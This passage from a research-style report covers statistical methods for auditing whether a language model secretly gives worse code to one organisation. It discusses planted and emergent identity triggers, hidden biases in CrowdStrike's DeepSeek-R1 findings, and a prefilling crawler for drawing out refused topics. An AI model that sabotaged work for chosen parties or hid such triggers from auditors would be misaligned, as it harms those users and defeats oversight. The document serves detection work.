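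Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness to a group as α × β, where α is the group's share of the population and β is the gap between its rate and the overall rate. A classifier fails if this product exceeds a chosen tolerance, γ, for any group in the class the auditor cares about, and the auditor's task is to find such a group if one exists.

They proved that this task is computationally equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*. In that problem, a learner gets labelled examples and must find a rule that predicts the labels slightly better than guessing, if the permitted class of rules contains one. "Agnostic" means that there may be no rule that predicts the labels perfectly.

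If a group gets unusual decisions, knowing who belongs to it helps to predict the decisions. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions better than guessing, either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out get unusual decisions. When half of all decisions are positive, a group with α × β = γ gives a rule that is right at least ½ + γ of the time, and a rule that accurate gives a group for which α × β is at least γ/2.

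Weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple classes of rules, including conjunctions such as "works at a bank and is based in Taiwan". So, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations for which no algorithm can audit every conjunction in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

This is a worst-case result, and auditing real populations may be easier. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as a rough substitute for a perfect learner and managed to audit groups built from 18 attributes in a real dataset on communities and crime. But assuming a simple distribution doesn't always help. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that auditing groups in which a weighted sum of attributes exceeds some threshold remains hard even when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The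 paper does give a method with guarantees for groups whose threshold is zero. However, if the attributes are centred on zero, each such group contains half the population, so the method can't be used to find a single organisation.

The hardness result matters less in the invented case, because the possible triggers can be listed. Kearns and colleagues point out that auditing is simple when the auditor can list the groups, because the work is then proportional to their number. Once a computer has the scored answers, it can easily go through 10,000 organisations or 4.06 million triples. Getting those answers takes more resources than searching them. The hardness result matters more when the trigger may be a conjunction of any length, because no computer can go through 10³¹ candidates.

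Their definition of unfairness also gives little weight to small groups. If an organisation sends one request in 10,000 and gets a defect rate 10 percentage points higher, its score is 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, so the invented model would pass at any tolerance above that. This weighting may be reasonable for a regulator who cares about total harm, but not for an auditor looking for sabotage against one organisation.

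The auditor in their proof also can't choose which people to sample. An auditor with only usage logs is in this position, and would need about 10.8 million records to get 1,080 answers for the invented organisation. The proof doesn't cover an auditor who can send prompts and so can name any organisation as often as needed.

Choosing the prompts does not always make the trigger easy to find. If the trigger requires a particular value for each of the 30 attributes, the model works normally for all but one of the 10³⁰ possible profiles. Its answers for those profiles don't help identify the remaining one, so an auditor with only black-box access can do no better than trying profiles one by one.

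### What makes the search smaller

Some candidates are usually more likely than others. According to *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025), the United Kingdom had 5.7 million private businesses at the start of 2025, of which only 8,335 had 250 or more employees. If the auditor has good reason to think an attacker would target a large British business, the list shrinks by a factor of almost 700. But the assumption could be wrong, since a ten-person firm that writes software for power stations might be a more attractive target than a supermarket chain.

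A guess about likely targets helps even if the auditor doesn't drop anyone from the list. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the trigger is among 100 of the 10,000 organisations. The auditor can test these first and reserve half of the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm for them. Each then needs about 750 answers per version, so the auditor has a 50% chance of having tested the trigger after 75,000 answers instead of 10.8 million.

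Grouping companies by corporate ownership can also shorten the list. Kech reports that 99% of organisations with an identifier have supplied information on their parent companies. If a trigger covers a whole corporate group and the model connects each subsidiary with its parent, the auditor could test one company from each group.

More generally, the auditor could test one organisation from each set of similar ones and hope that the trigger's effect spreads to its neighbours, as it did when Lamerton and Roger left near misses out of the training data. This may reduce the number of answers needed only modestly, because the effect is usually weaker for neighbours. Their model showed the hidden behaviour in 77% of conversations about the intended politician and 19% of those about others. If the invented model's 10-point gap also shrank to about a quarter, or 2.5 points, testing one organisation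 from each set of 20 would take about 6 million answers per version, a reduction of less than half. The method would fail if the model did not treat the organisations in a set as similar.

### Identity cues outside the text

A trigger may also depend on something the auditor's prompts never contain. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech models to misbehave when a particular person speaks, a cue missing from the transcript.

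Account data can have a similar effect. A chatbot or coding assistant may add the user's name, region or employer to the prompt without showing the user. Some products also have a memory feature, which keeps notes on earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts. The model may therefore receive the employer's name even if the user doesn't mention it in the current request. An auditor who starts every test from a fresh account would not trigger the underperformance.

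Memory also makes the candidate triggers harder to count. A user's notes might mention a city, a programming language and an unusual product, which together could identify one company without naming it. The auditor would have to treat the combination as a trigger, and few lists of attributes would include the product.

If the product puts identity information into the prompt as text, an auditor who knows the format can imitate it and test many identities from one account. But the product might use account data to decide which model answers or how long it may work on a request. In that case, even complete access to one model's weights would not reveal the difference, and the auditor would need separate test accounts that the product recognises as belonging to different organisations.

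## Drawing up a list of candidate identities

The auditor can build the list of candidates from guesses about who would want to harm whom, records of who uses the model, and suggestions from another language model. Each source misses triggers that another would catch.

Leaving a candidate off the list is much worse than ranking it too low, because the auditor won't test an organisation that isn't listed. If the auditor allots more of the accepted false-alarm risk to likelier targets, testing an organisation with only a tenth of an equal share takes about 1,270 answers per version instead of 1,080.

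### Ranking by motive

To rank candidates by motive, the auditor first asks who could have changed the model. It might be the developer, a government with power over the developer, or an outsider who slipped documents into the training data. The auditor then lists the parties each might want to harm, such as business rivals, critics, opponents in court or a hostile country's military suppliers. The auditor can find many of the names in sanctions lists and court records.

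CrowdStrike's list for DeepSeek-R1 went well beyond the obvious places and groups. It included a company tracking Chinese hackers, a laboratory studying coronaviruses, a human-rights organisation and the Islamic State. The Islamic State had the highest defect rate in the press reports, but a list of China's particular opponents might well have left it out.

Considering motive helps little in identifying emergent triggers, because nobody chose the disfavoured party. For a planted trigger, the auditor has to guess who the attacker is before guessing the target, and an attacker who expects this kind of audit can choose a target that seems unremarkable.

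### Using the deployment's customers

A customer list covers everyone who uses the product directly, and it could supply the 10,000 organisations in the invented case. If the auditor works for a company considering buying the model, the most important candidate is that company. Testing that one name takes about 290 answers per version, which would cost roughly $6 in total at one cent per answer. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it rather than rely on generic benchmarks.

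The customer list leaves out customers' own clients. If a contractor uses the model to write software for a hospital, the hospital's name may be in the prompt but not in the billing records. Those records also rarely show a user's dialect or education. When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody has a complete list of users.

### Having a model propose candidates

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated both the listing and the testing. They looked for factors that change a model's yes-or-no decisions but that the model doesn't cite as a reason in its written reasoning. They used three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a job, approving loans and admitting university applicants. For each task, their pipeline works as follows:

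1. It sorts the inputs, such as résumés, into 10 clusters by similarity of meaning and takes three from each.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads these 30 inputs and proposes factors, which the researchers call *concepts*, that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers. For each concept, it describes one edit that strengthens it and one that weakens it.
3. A cheaper model applies both edits to each input. For Spanish fluency, one version of a résumé gains the words "Fluent in Spanish" and the other loses any mention of Spanish.
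4. A third model rates up to 100 of these pairs per concept on whether anything else changed that could affect the decision. The pipeline keeps the concept if at least 75% of the pairs get one of the top two ratings out of five.
5. The tested model decides on the original inputs. If it cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of these answers, the pipeline drops the concept.
6. The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 inputs, then on further batches that double in size. After each batch, the pipeline applies McNemar's test and again drops concepts that the model cites too often, this time counting only pairs with different decisions.

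The generator proposed 647 concepts for the three tasks. The pipeline removed 91 as duplicates and 235 as confounded, leaving 321. Résumé length was one of the confounded concepts. The model that wrote the short versions had cut achievements and job details, so a preference for the long versions could have been reasonable.

### Stopping a test early

The pipeline applies the Bonferroni correction by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of concepts that enter testing, including those it later drops. Dividing by only the number of concepts that remain would understate the risk of a false alarm, since every tested concept had a chance to produce one.

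Checking the results after each batch creates another risk. An auditor who stops at the first significant result gives chance several opportunities to produce one. The *O'Brien–Fleming rule*, which comes from clinical trials, makes the early checks much stricter. Arcuschin and colleagues stop and report an effect if its p-value falls below

α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z ÷ √t)]

where t is the fraction of the available inputs used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cut-off that the corrected threshold would require at the end. With 100 concepts, the final threshold is 0.0005. Halfway through, the p-value has to be below about 0.00000085, and a quarter of the way through, below about 3 in a trillion. Only a very large effect can end a test that early.

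*Futility stopping* ends tests that are unlikely to succeed. The pipeline applies this rule only after at least 25 pairs have produced different decisions. It then simulates the rest of the test many times, assuming that the effect seen so far is the true one, and drops the concept if fewer than 1% of the simulations reach significance. Together, the two rules reduced the number of pairs tested by about 40% and the total cost by about a third.

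For the invented coding model, futility stopping could save more. Suppose the auditor plans 1,080 answers per version for each organisation and checks once, after 270. The 1% rule would then drop about 80% of the unaffected organisations, cutting the total from 10.8 million answers per version to about 4.3 million. The chance of finding the real trigger would fall from 80% to about 76%, because the rule would occasionally drop it. Stopping early for a clear effect saves almost nothing here, since only one of the 10,000 candidates has an effect.

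### What the pipeline found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found 52 effects, which ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points and averaged 3.4. In one of the two largest, Claude Sonnet 4 approved more loans when the application described the applicant as belonging to an ethnic minority. In one pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model flagged the income as possible fraud when he was Caucasian and called it strong when he was African American.

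The pipeline found effects of gender and race that other researchers had already found by hand. It also found some that a list based on motive would be unlikely to include. QwQ-32B, a Chinese model, invited applicants to interview 4 percentage points more often when their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, which the job didn't require. Two of Google's Gemma models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application used formal language.

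The researchers then tried other languages on four models, with 200 pairs for each language and model. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. This suggests the models may have responded partly to an ethnic association and not just to the skill, but none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

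If each of the 21 combinations of model and task has a 5% risk of a false alarm, about one combination should have chance findings. The correction doesn't protect against confounded pairs. A model screened for those, and one of the researchers checked it by rating 75 pairs by hand. The researcher's rating differed from the model's by more than one point out of five in 20% of cases.

About a third of the reported confidence intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. The researchers probably calculated them as if the two versions came from unrelated inputs, which would make the intervals too wide.

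Missed effects are a bigger concern for an auditor. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs per concept, the pipeline has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4 to 5 points, so it will often miss smaller ones. When the researchers ran the loan task on one model with five random seeds, they found a gender effect in all five runs but an effect of minority ethnicity in only two.

They call their effect sizes lower bounds because the strict thresholds suppress borderline findings. Strict thresholds do make the list incomplete, but they also tend to exaggerate the effects that pass, since a small effect is more likely to pass when chance has made it look larger.

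The researchers also planted 40 biases through hidden instructions, and the pipeline found 34 of them. This is limited reassurance, because the instructions told the model to always approve or reject certain applicants, which is a far stronger effect than a 10-point shift. They took the planted biases from concepts the pipeline had already proposed, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the generator fails to propose the right one.

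The whole study cost about $5,000, or $97 per effect found. Each of the 2.3 million decisions on edited inputs cost about 0.15 cents. At that price, the 21.6 million answers for the invented case, including controls, would cost about $33,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a program usually takes more text than a loan decision.

An earlier audit of another model might also supply candidates. All the gender effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found were in favour of women, and all the race or ethnicity effects were in favour of minorities, so these attributes would be worth testing early in a new model. But when Eren and colleagues ranked occupations across different models and benchmarks, the rankings had a median correlation of 0.001, so an occupation's low rank in one audit would not help in choosing candidates for the next.

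### Changing the pipeline to measure quality of work

The yes-or-no decisions are the easiest part to change. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest replacing them with any relevant measurement, such as a quality score. If the scoring rule only marks each program as sound or faulty, McNemar's test still works. If it gives grades from 1 to 5, the auditor can test whether the average difference within pairs is zero.

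Finding suitable tasks may be harder. Gupta and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on 16,117 programs that GPT-OSS-120B had written for users with different identities. The scanner flagged 916 issues, 908 of them low-severity and none high-severity, and they found no systematic pattern by identity. Ordinary programming exercises may offer few opportunities for a serious security flaw. An auditor looking for insecure code needs tasks that involve things like passwords, payments or databases.

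The larger problem is that the generator is given only 30 inputs. If the disfavoured organisation sends one request in 10,000, the chance that a random sample of 30 includes it is about 0.3%. Even if the sample included it, the generator would probably not propose it. Its instructions ask for general categories, forbid company names in the edits, and require each concept to contrast two specific classes, "never one-vs-many". The invented trigger is a one-vs-many contrast, between one organisation and all the others.

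The auditor can supply a list of names instead of using the generator, as the researchers did with languages. A simple program can then insert each name into the same sentence. This avoids using a model to write the variants, which made up a quarter of the study's cost, and prevents accidental changes to the rest of the prompt. The name itself may still suggest a country or an industry.

A language model can still suggest kinds of organisation that the auditor hasn't considered, and the auditor can look up the names in a register. But if the auditor shows the model some early results and asks for more candidates like the worst ones, its suggestions may be too narrow. For example, a model that has seen poor code for two banks might keep suggesting banks. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit in a very different task, in which eleven language models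 tried to work out a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether each one fitted. The models often proposed sequences that would confirm their current guess, and found the rule less often as a result. Instructions designed to counter this habit raised the success rate from 42% to 56%. The auditor should also test any candidate suggested by early results on new answers, because those results may have been due to chance.

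Finally, the pipeline drops any factor that the model openly cites. In the hiring task, this removed 59 of the 90 concepts for GPT-4.1. Arcuschin and colleagues did this because they wanted to find influences that someone reading the model's reasoning would miss. But an auditor of work quality wants to find the disfavoured party whether or not the model mentions it. For example, the pipeline excluded English proficiency in hiring because the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning, yet when the researchers tested it, it changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, more than three times the largest of the 52 reported effects.

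The auditor should therefore keep such candidates and treat a citation as a clue. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes noted in its reasoning that "Falun Gong is a sensitive group", which would be a good reason to move that name up the list. But a coding model may also mention a client just because the prompt did, so a mention alone isn't evidence of worse work. Even the pipeline's detector, which is supposed to ignore passing mentions, had mistaken related terms for an admission in all six of the planted biases it missed.

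### Crawling for refused topics

Finding candidates through a model's refusals takes much less effort. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that collects refused topics by using each one to find the next.

The crawler starts by prompting the model about "a sensitive topic". It also writes the beginning of the model's answer (*prefilling*), with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list, and the crawler keeps the first 10 entries. After removing duplicates, it has the model write six requests about each new topic and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the topic counts as refused and becomes a starting point for another round.

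The researchers first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, whose public training data cover 36 kinds of request that the model should refuse. They report that the crawler found 31 within 1,000 prompts, though their breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model what it refuses to discuss found 28 with fewer prompts.

The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It found refusals about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and protests, which direct questions had not revealed. CrowdStrike tested what appears to be the same model and found that its code often showed even stronger political biases than the full DeepSeek-R1's. An auditor who knew nothing about Chinese politics could therefore have used the crawler to find Tibet, one of the labels that CrowdStrike linked to less secure code.

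The auditor has to crawl the exact version of the model that people use. Perplexity, an AI search company, had retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its censorship. When compressed to 8 bits, the retrained model refused ten groups of topics that it didn't refuse at full numerical precision. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision version but was serving the compressed one, and later fixed the problem. Prefilling is always possible with downloaded weights, but in 2025 most commercial services didn't allow it.

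A refused topic is only a candidate, because a model may refuse to discuss a subject and still write normal code for organisations connected with it. It may also write worse code for an organisation whose requests it never refuses. Refusals usually come from training a model to avoid certain subjects, but a drop in quality can emerge without such training. Someone who plants a trigger also has good reason to avoid refusals, since the organisation would notice them. The invented coding model accepts the disfavoured organisation's requests as readily as anyone else's, so the crawler would not find that organisation.

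An auditor who can read a model's reasoning could also add topics on which the reasoning is unusually short. DeepSeek-R1-70B ended its reasoning immediately in 96% of refusals and in some other answers, including long ones that followed the Chinese government's official position. However, it also did this in many harmless short answers, so this method would produce a lot of false leads.

The auditor could instead keep the crawler's way of generating topics and replace the refusal test with a test of code quality, but checking each topic would then take nearly 100 times as many answers. Six requests are enough to detect refusals only because a model refuses some topics most of the time. Detecting a rise in the defect rate from 20% to 30% takes about 580 answers, including the controls.

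## Testing many identities with fewer queries

Collecting 1,080 answers for each of the 10,000 organisations, plus an equal number of controls, takes 21.6 million answers, nearly all of them for organisations where the model performs normally. Statisticians and software testers have developed designs that use fewer tests on such candidates.

The auditor can save many queries by giving all 10,000 organisations the same tasks and using the other 9,999 as a matched control for each one. The auditor then knows the normal defect rate almost exactly, so about 490 answers per organisation, or 4.9 million in total, give 80% power. This works only if ordinary company names all have about the same effect on the code. The calculations below use this kind of control and the Bonferroni correction, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

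### Dropping candidates in stages

Statisticians call this problem *best-arm identification*, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces many machines with unknown payouts and must find the best one in a limited number of pulls. Here each organisation is a machine, each answer is a pull, and a faulty answer is a payout.

In a simple two-stage version, the auditor collects 50 answers for each of 10,000 organisations, keeps the 1,000 organisations with the most faults, and collects 1,000 new answers for each of those. That takes 500,000 + 1,000,000 = 1.5 million answers.

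The auditor may drop the disfavoured organisation in the first stage if it happens to get few faulty answers. It averages 15 faulty answers out of 50, while the others average 10. But about 600 of the others will have 15 or more by chance, and about 500 will have exactly 14, so the auditor has to draw lots to decide which of those with 14 to keep. The disfavoured organisation has 13 or fewer faulty answers 33% of the time and loses the draw another 2% or 3% of the time, so the auditor drops it with a probability of about 35%.

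If the disfavoured organisation survives the first round, 1,000 new answers are almost always enough to detect it, so the design finds it about 65% of the time. Splitting the same 1.5 million answers into 100 per organisation in the first round and 500 per survivor lowers the chance of dropping the disfavoured organisation early to 15% and raises the overall chance of finding it to about 75%.

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version with more stages, *sequential halving*. It drops the better-looking half of the candidates in every round and splits the budget equally between rounds. With n candidates and a budget of T answers, each of the S candidates still in the running gets

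T ÷ (S × log₂ n)

answers per round, with the logarithm rounded up. For 10,000 organisations there are 14 rounds. A budget of 1.5 million allows about 107,000 answers per round, so each organisation gets only 10 answers in the first round, and the disfavoured one drops out there about 25% of the time. If each round counts only its own answers, it survives to the end about 57% of the time.

In the invented case, equal rounds are worse than the two-stage design because the last round uses 107,000 answers on only two organisations. Equal rounds make more sense when some candidates are nearly as bad as the worst one, since telling those apart takes many answers. Here, all the others are equally good.

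No staging rule can avoid spending something on every candidate. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) cites a lower bound on the probability of error, which on the hardest problems is at least roughly

exp(−T ÷ (H × log n))

where H measures difficulty. To calculate H, one takes each candidate's gap to the worst one, squares it, and adds up the reciprocals. In the invented case H is 9,999 ÷ 0.1², or about a million. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give an exact budget, but H doubles when the list does.

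The auditor can't reuse answers from the first stage as evidence in the second. Because the auditor selects organisations for having many faults, those that get normal work but survive 50 answers have an average defect rate of about 30% in those answers, the same as the disfavoured organisation's true rate. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that, under sequential halving, the average result of a candidate that doesn't win is too low, so the auditor can't use an eliminated organisation's defect rate to certify that it gets normal work. Sequential halving always ends with one name, even if the model disfavours nobody, so the auditor has to test that name on new answers.

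The two-stage design's main assumption is that the effect shows up in the early answers. If the worse code appears in only one of ten task types and the first 50 tasks mix the types evenly, the design drops the affected organisation about 86% of the time, almost as often as it drops any other.

Researchers have used best-arm identification on language models, but nobody appears to have published a search for an identity trigger that uses it. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) treats each prompt as an arm and looks for the best one, while *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) looks for the best-scoring method without running every test. The most similar approach is the early-stopping rules that Arcuschin and colleagues used, which evaluate each candidate separately instead of ranking candidates against each other.

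An auditor who borrows such a method should check what it costs for small gaps. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the model from which another was derived. It drops a candidate once its match rate falls clearly below the leader's, allowing each of them a margin of error of

√(log(4t² ÷ α) ÷ 2t)

after t prompts, where α is the accepted risk of error. With α at 5%, separating 20% from 30% would take about 4,200 answers per organisation, more than eight times as many as simply testing each one. The margin is wide because it has to hold however often the tester checks the results.

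### Several identities in one test

During the Second World War, the US authorities tested the blood of every man called up for service for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing samples from several men and testing the mixture. If it is negative, all of them are healthy. If it is positive, the laboratory retests each man. For groups of n men and a share p infected, the number of tests relative to testing everyone is

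(n + 1) ÷ n − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a prevalence of 1%, the best group size is 11, and the laboratory needs 20% as many tests as it would if it tested everyone individually. At a prevalence of 15%, it needs 72% as many, even with the best group size. If one man in a population of 10,000 were infected, testing in groups of 100 would take about 200 tests, or 2% as many.

An auditor could imitate this by naming ten organisations in one prompt, for instance as joint owners of a software library, and using a prompt with ten other names as the control. If the model wrote code as bad when the disfavoured organisation was among the ten as when it was named alone, the auditor would need roughly a tenth as many answers.

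Dorfman could rely on a syphilis test that stayed positive even when samples were heavily diluted. A language model might respond less to a name that shares the prompt with nine others. If the 10-point gap shrank in proportion, to 1 point, each group would need about 100 times as many answers, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. With a tenth as many groups, the total would be ten times the number needed to test each organisation alone. In general, putting g names in a prompt saves answers only if the gap shrinks by less than a factor of √g. For ten names, the gap has to stay above about 3.2 points. There appears to be no published measurement of how a name's effect changes when other names share the prompt.

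Dorfman also considered tests that measure how impure a sample is, where a pooled sample gives the average impurity of its members. He noted that pooling then saves many tests only if the acceptable limit is well above the impurity of ordinary batches. A defect rate of 30% is not far above the ordinary 20%, so pooling would not save many tests here.

Later work allows for errors in the tests. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, survey methods for noisy tests and for searches with a limited number of stages. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) studies searches that choose each group based on earlier results, mainly under a noise model in which every result has the same chance of being wrong. That model leaves out dilution, because it treats results from large and small groups as equally reliable. This work also usually assumes much rarer errors than those in the invented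 model. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) notes that people often consider a test for screening only when it misclassifies very few samples. A single answer from the invented model falls far short of that standard, since 20% of answers for ordinary organisations are faulty and would wrongly flag them, while 70% of answers for the disfavoured one are sound and would miss it.

Noise alone would not make the method impractical. One answer gives at most about 0.0097 bits of information about whether the disfavoured organisation is in the prompt. Identifying one organisation out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, so the theoretical minimum is about 1,400 answers. But an auditor could get near that minimum only with prompts that each name about half the list, and one name among 5,000 seems unlikely to have its full effect.

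The auditor can avoid crowded prompts by testing a broad category first and its members afterwards. Suppose the 10,000 organisations fall into 100 categories, such as "a Norwegian shipping company". If the model writes worse code for a whole category, the auditor can find that category with 320 answers per category, or 32,000 in total. *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2016) proposes a similar procedure that eliminates whole blocks of candidates and then picks the best candidate in the last remaining block.

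This design fails when the trigger is highly selective. If the model underperforms only when it sees one company's name, it will write normal code for "a Norwegian shipping company". Filling the category with real names doesn't help either. If the auditor spreads 320 answers over 100 shipping companies, only about three are for the disfavoured one, and the average gap falls to 0.1 points.

Testing categories first therefore suits emergent triggers better than planted ones, which an attacker can make highly selective. CrowdStrike's results for the label "based in Tibet" suggest that some effects may be visible at the category level, but the company did not then search within a category for specific identities. No published study appears to have tried either form of group testing on identity triggers in a language model.

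### Many attributes in one prompt

A prompt can hold only a few organisations, but it can easily hold many attributes of one user. Software testers similarly put many settings in each test to look for faults that occur only when two settings are combined. They list their test cases in a *covering array*, which *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) defines as a table with N rows and k columns, each filled with v possible values, in which any t columns contain all vᵗ combinations at least once.

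Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, prints a table that covers every pair for four attributes with three values each. With invented attributes filled in, it looks like this:

| Prompt | Country | Industry | User's job | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taiwan | Bank | Intern | Python |
| 2 | Brazil | Hospital | Engineer | Python |
| 3 | Norway | Games studio | Manager | Python |
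| 4 | Taiwan | Hospital | Manager | Java |
| 5 | Brazil | Games studio | Intern | Java |
| 6 | Norway | Bank | Engineer | Java |
| 7 | Taiwan | Games studio | Engineer | Go |
| 8 | Brazil | Bank | Manager | Go |
| 9 | Norway | Hospital | Intern | Go |

These nine prompts cover all 54 pairs, whereas testing every possible profile would take 81 prompts. The saving grows with the number of attributes. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, 180 tests cover every pair of values for 20 sensors with 10 values each. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, so 30 attributes with 10 values each should take about 205 prompts. Each prompt would cover 435 of the 43,500 pairs.

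One crash is enough to reveal a fault in ordinary software, but the invented model also writes faulty code for profiles without the trigger, so the auditor has to run every profile many times. Finding a profile with a 30% defect rate among 205 takes about 340 answers per profile, or 70,000 in total. Testing the pairs one by one, each with its own control, takes 52 million answers per version.

The auditor then has a failing profile that contains 435 pairs of attributes. To find the pair that raises the defect rate, the auditor can change one attribute at a time. If the trigger is a bank in Taiwan, the defect rate will fall back to 20% when either the country or the industry changes, and stay at 30% for the other 28 changes. At about 315 answers per altered profile, this takes about 9,400 more answers. *Locating arrays* have rows chosen so that the set of failing tests identifies the combination.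 *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) draws on this research.

Harmless attributes can also raise a profile's defect rate. Suppose each attribute value raises or lowers the rate by about 1 point. With 30 attributes, profiles would typically differ from the average by √30 ≈ 5.5 points, and about seven of the 205 profiles would be at least 10 points above average without containing any trigger.

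A simple remedy is to draw a new random profile for every answer. Random testing is inefficient for deterministic software. Kuhn and colleagues report that covering all triples of 10 parameters with four values each takes 151 tests from a covering array but about 914 random ones. With noisy answers, however, each pair has to appear hundreds of times anyway, and random profiles achieve that without special construction. After 54,000 answers, each pair has appeared about 540 times, alongside different identities each time, so most of the small effects of those other identities cancel out. The auditor can test all 43,500 pairs on the same answers, with no separate step to isolate the pair responsible. For the 4.06 million triples, about 710,000 answers are enough.

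All these figures assume that a bank in Taiwan gets equally bad code when the prompt also mentions 28 other facts about the client. Dilution could weaken the effect, and a prompt with 30 facts about the client is also unlike a real request. A compromise is to mention six random attributes at a time. Each prompt then contains 15 pairs instead of 435, so the search needs 29 times as many answers, or about 1.6 million.

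The method also loses most of its advantage when one attribute has thousands of values. A covering array needs at least as many rows as there are combinations of its two largest attributes. If the trigger is one of 10,000 client organisations together with one of 10 task types, the array needs 100,000 rows, because each request has only one client. With enough repeats to overcome the noise, the search takes about 57 million answers.

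Published work has used covering arrays to test language models, but apparently not to find identity triggers. *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023) uses them to replace words in a sentence with synonyms. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues use combinatorial testing to study robustness in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for bias tied to combinations of attributes, but it examines the tone and sentiment of the answers rather than the quality of the model's work.

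### Testing whether anyone is disfavoured

Sometimes the auditor only wants to know whether the model disfavours anyone. This can take less data, because evidence about many parties adds up even when the evidence about each one is inconclusive.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, develop an idea that the statistician John Tukey taught through a story. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey suggested testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin's statistic, *higher criticism*, makes this comparison at many significance levels α and takes the largest value of

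√n × (share of tests significant at α − α) ÷ √(α(1 − α))

Suppose the invented model disfavoured 100 of the 10,000 organisations instead of one, and the auditor had collected 50 answers for each. The expected number of organisations with 17 or more faulty answers would be about 174, compared with 144 if none were disfavoured. The difference is 2.5 standard deviations, so an auditor who had fixed this cut-off in advance would detect it about 80% of the time. With higher criticism, the auditor doesn't need to guess the right cut-off, but can only detect a somewhat larger difference as reliably.

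This takes 500,000 answers, about a tenth of the number needed to identify the disfavoured organisations reliably. The auditor still wouldn't know which organisations are disfavoured, since about 143 of the 174 would be getting normal work.

With only one disfavoured organisation, the expected number rises from 144 to 144.3, which nobody could notice. Donoho and Jin work out how strong an effect has to be before any test can detect it. They write the share of affected candidates as n^(−β) and the average score of an affected candidate, in standard deviations, as √(2r × ln n). For large n, detection is possible only if

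- r > β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

If the model disfavours only one organisation among n, we are at the limit β = 1, where r must exceed 1. With 10,000 candidates, that organisation must score about 4.3 standard deviations, which takes about 295 answers per organisation. It then has a good chance of being the most extreme on the list, so the auditor can usually name it as well.

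Donoho and Jin prove that once β reaches ¾, looking only at the most extreme candidate works as well as higher criticism. Among 10,000 organisations, that means about ten disfavoured parties or fewer. These results are for very large n, and they warn that the required n can be enormous close to the boundary.

An *overdispersion test* is simpler. If every organisation has the same defect rate, the number of defects per organisation varies by a known amount. Real differences between organisations add extra variation, which the test measures. If the model disfavoured 500 of the 10,000 organisations, the test could detect this with 13 answers per organisation, or 130,000 in total. If it disfavoured only one, the test would need about 5,600 answers per organisation, or 56 million in total, because the extra variation from one organisation is small compared with the random variation among the other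 9,999. Identifying that organisation directly takes far fewer answers. Donoho and Jin prove a similar result for Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from all the tests. It fails when the number of affected candidates is well below the square root of the total number of candidates, which is 100 in this case.

Both tests assume that all organisations that aren't disfavoured have the same defect rate. If ordinary names raised or lowered the rate by about 2 percentage points, around 200 organisations would have 17 or more faults out of 50. That is more than the 174 expected with 100 disfavoured organisations, so a positive result might only mean that ordinary names slightly affect the defect rate. Neither test appears to have been used in a published search for identity triggers in a language model.

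### Choosing a design

| Suspected trigger | Design | Answers in the invented case | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole category of organisations | Categories first | 32,000 | The model responds only to an exact name |
| Two attributes together | Random profiles of 30 attributes | 54,000 | Other details in the prompt weaken the effect |
| Many organisations, identities not needed | Higher criticism | 500,000 for 100 disfavoured parties | Ordinary names also change the defect rate |
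| One named organisation | Two-stage elimination | 1.5 million, for a 75% chance of success | The effect appears only on rare tasks |

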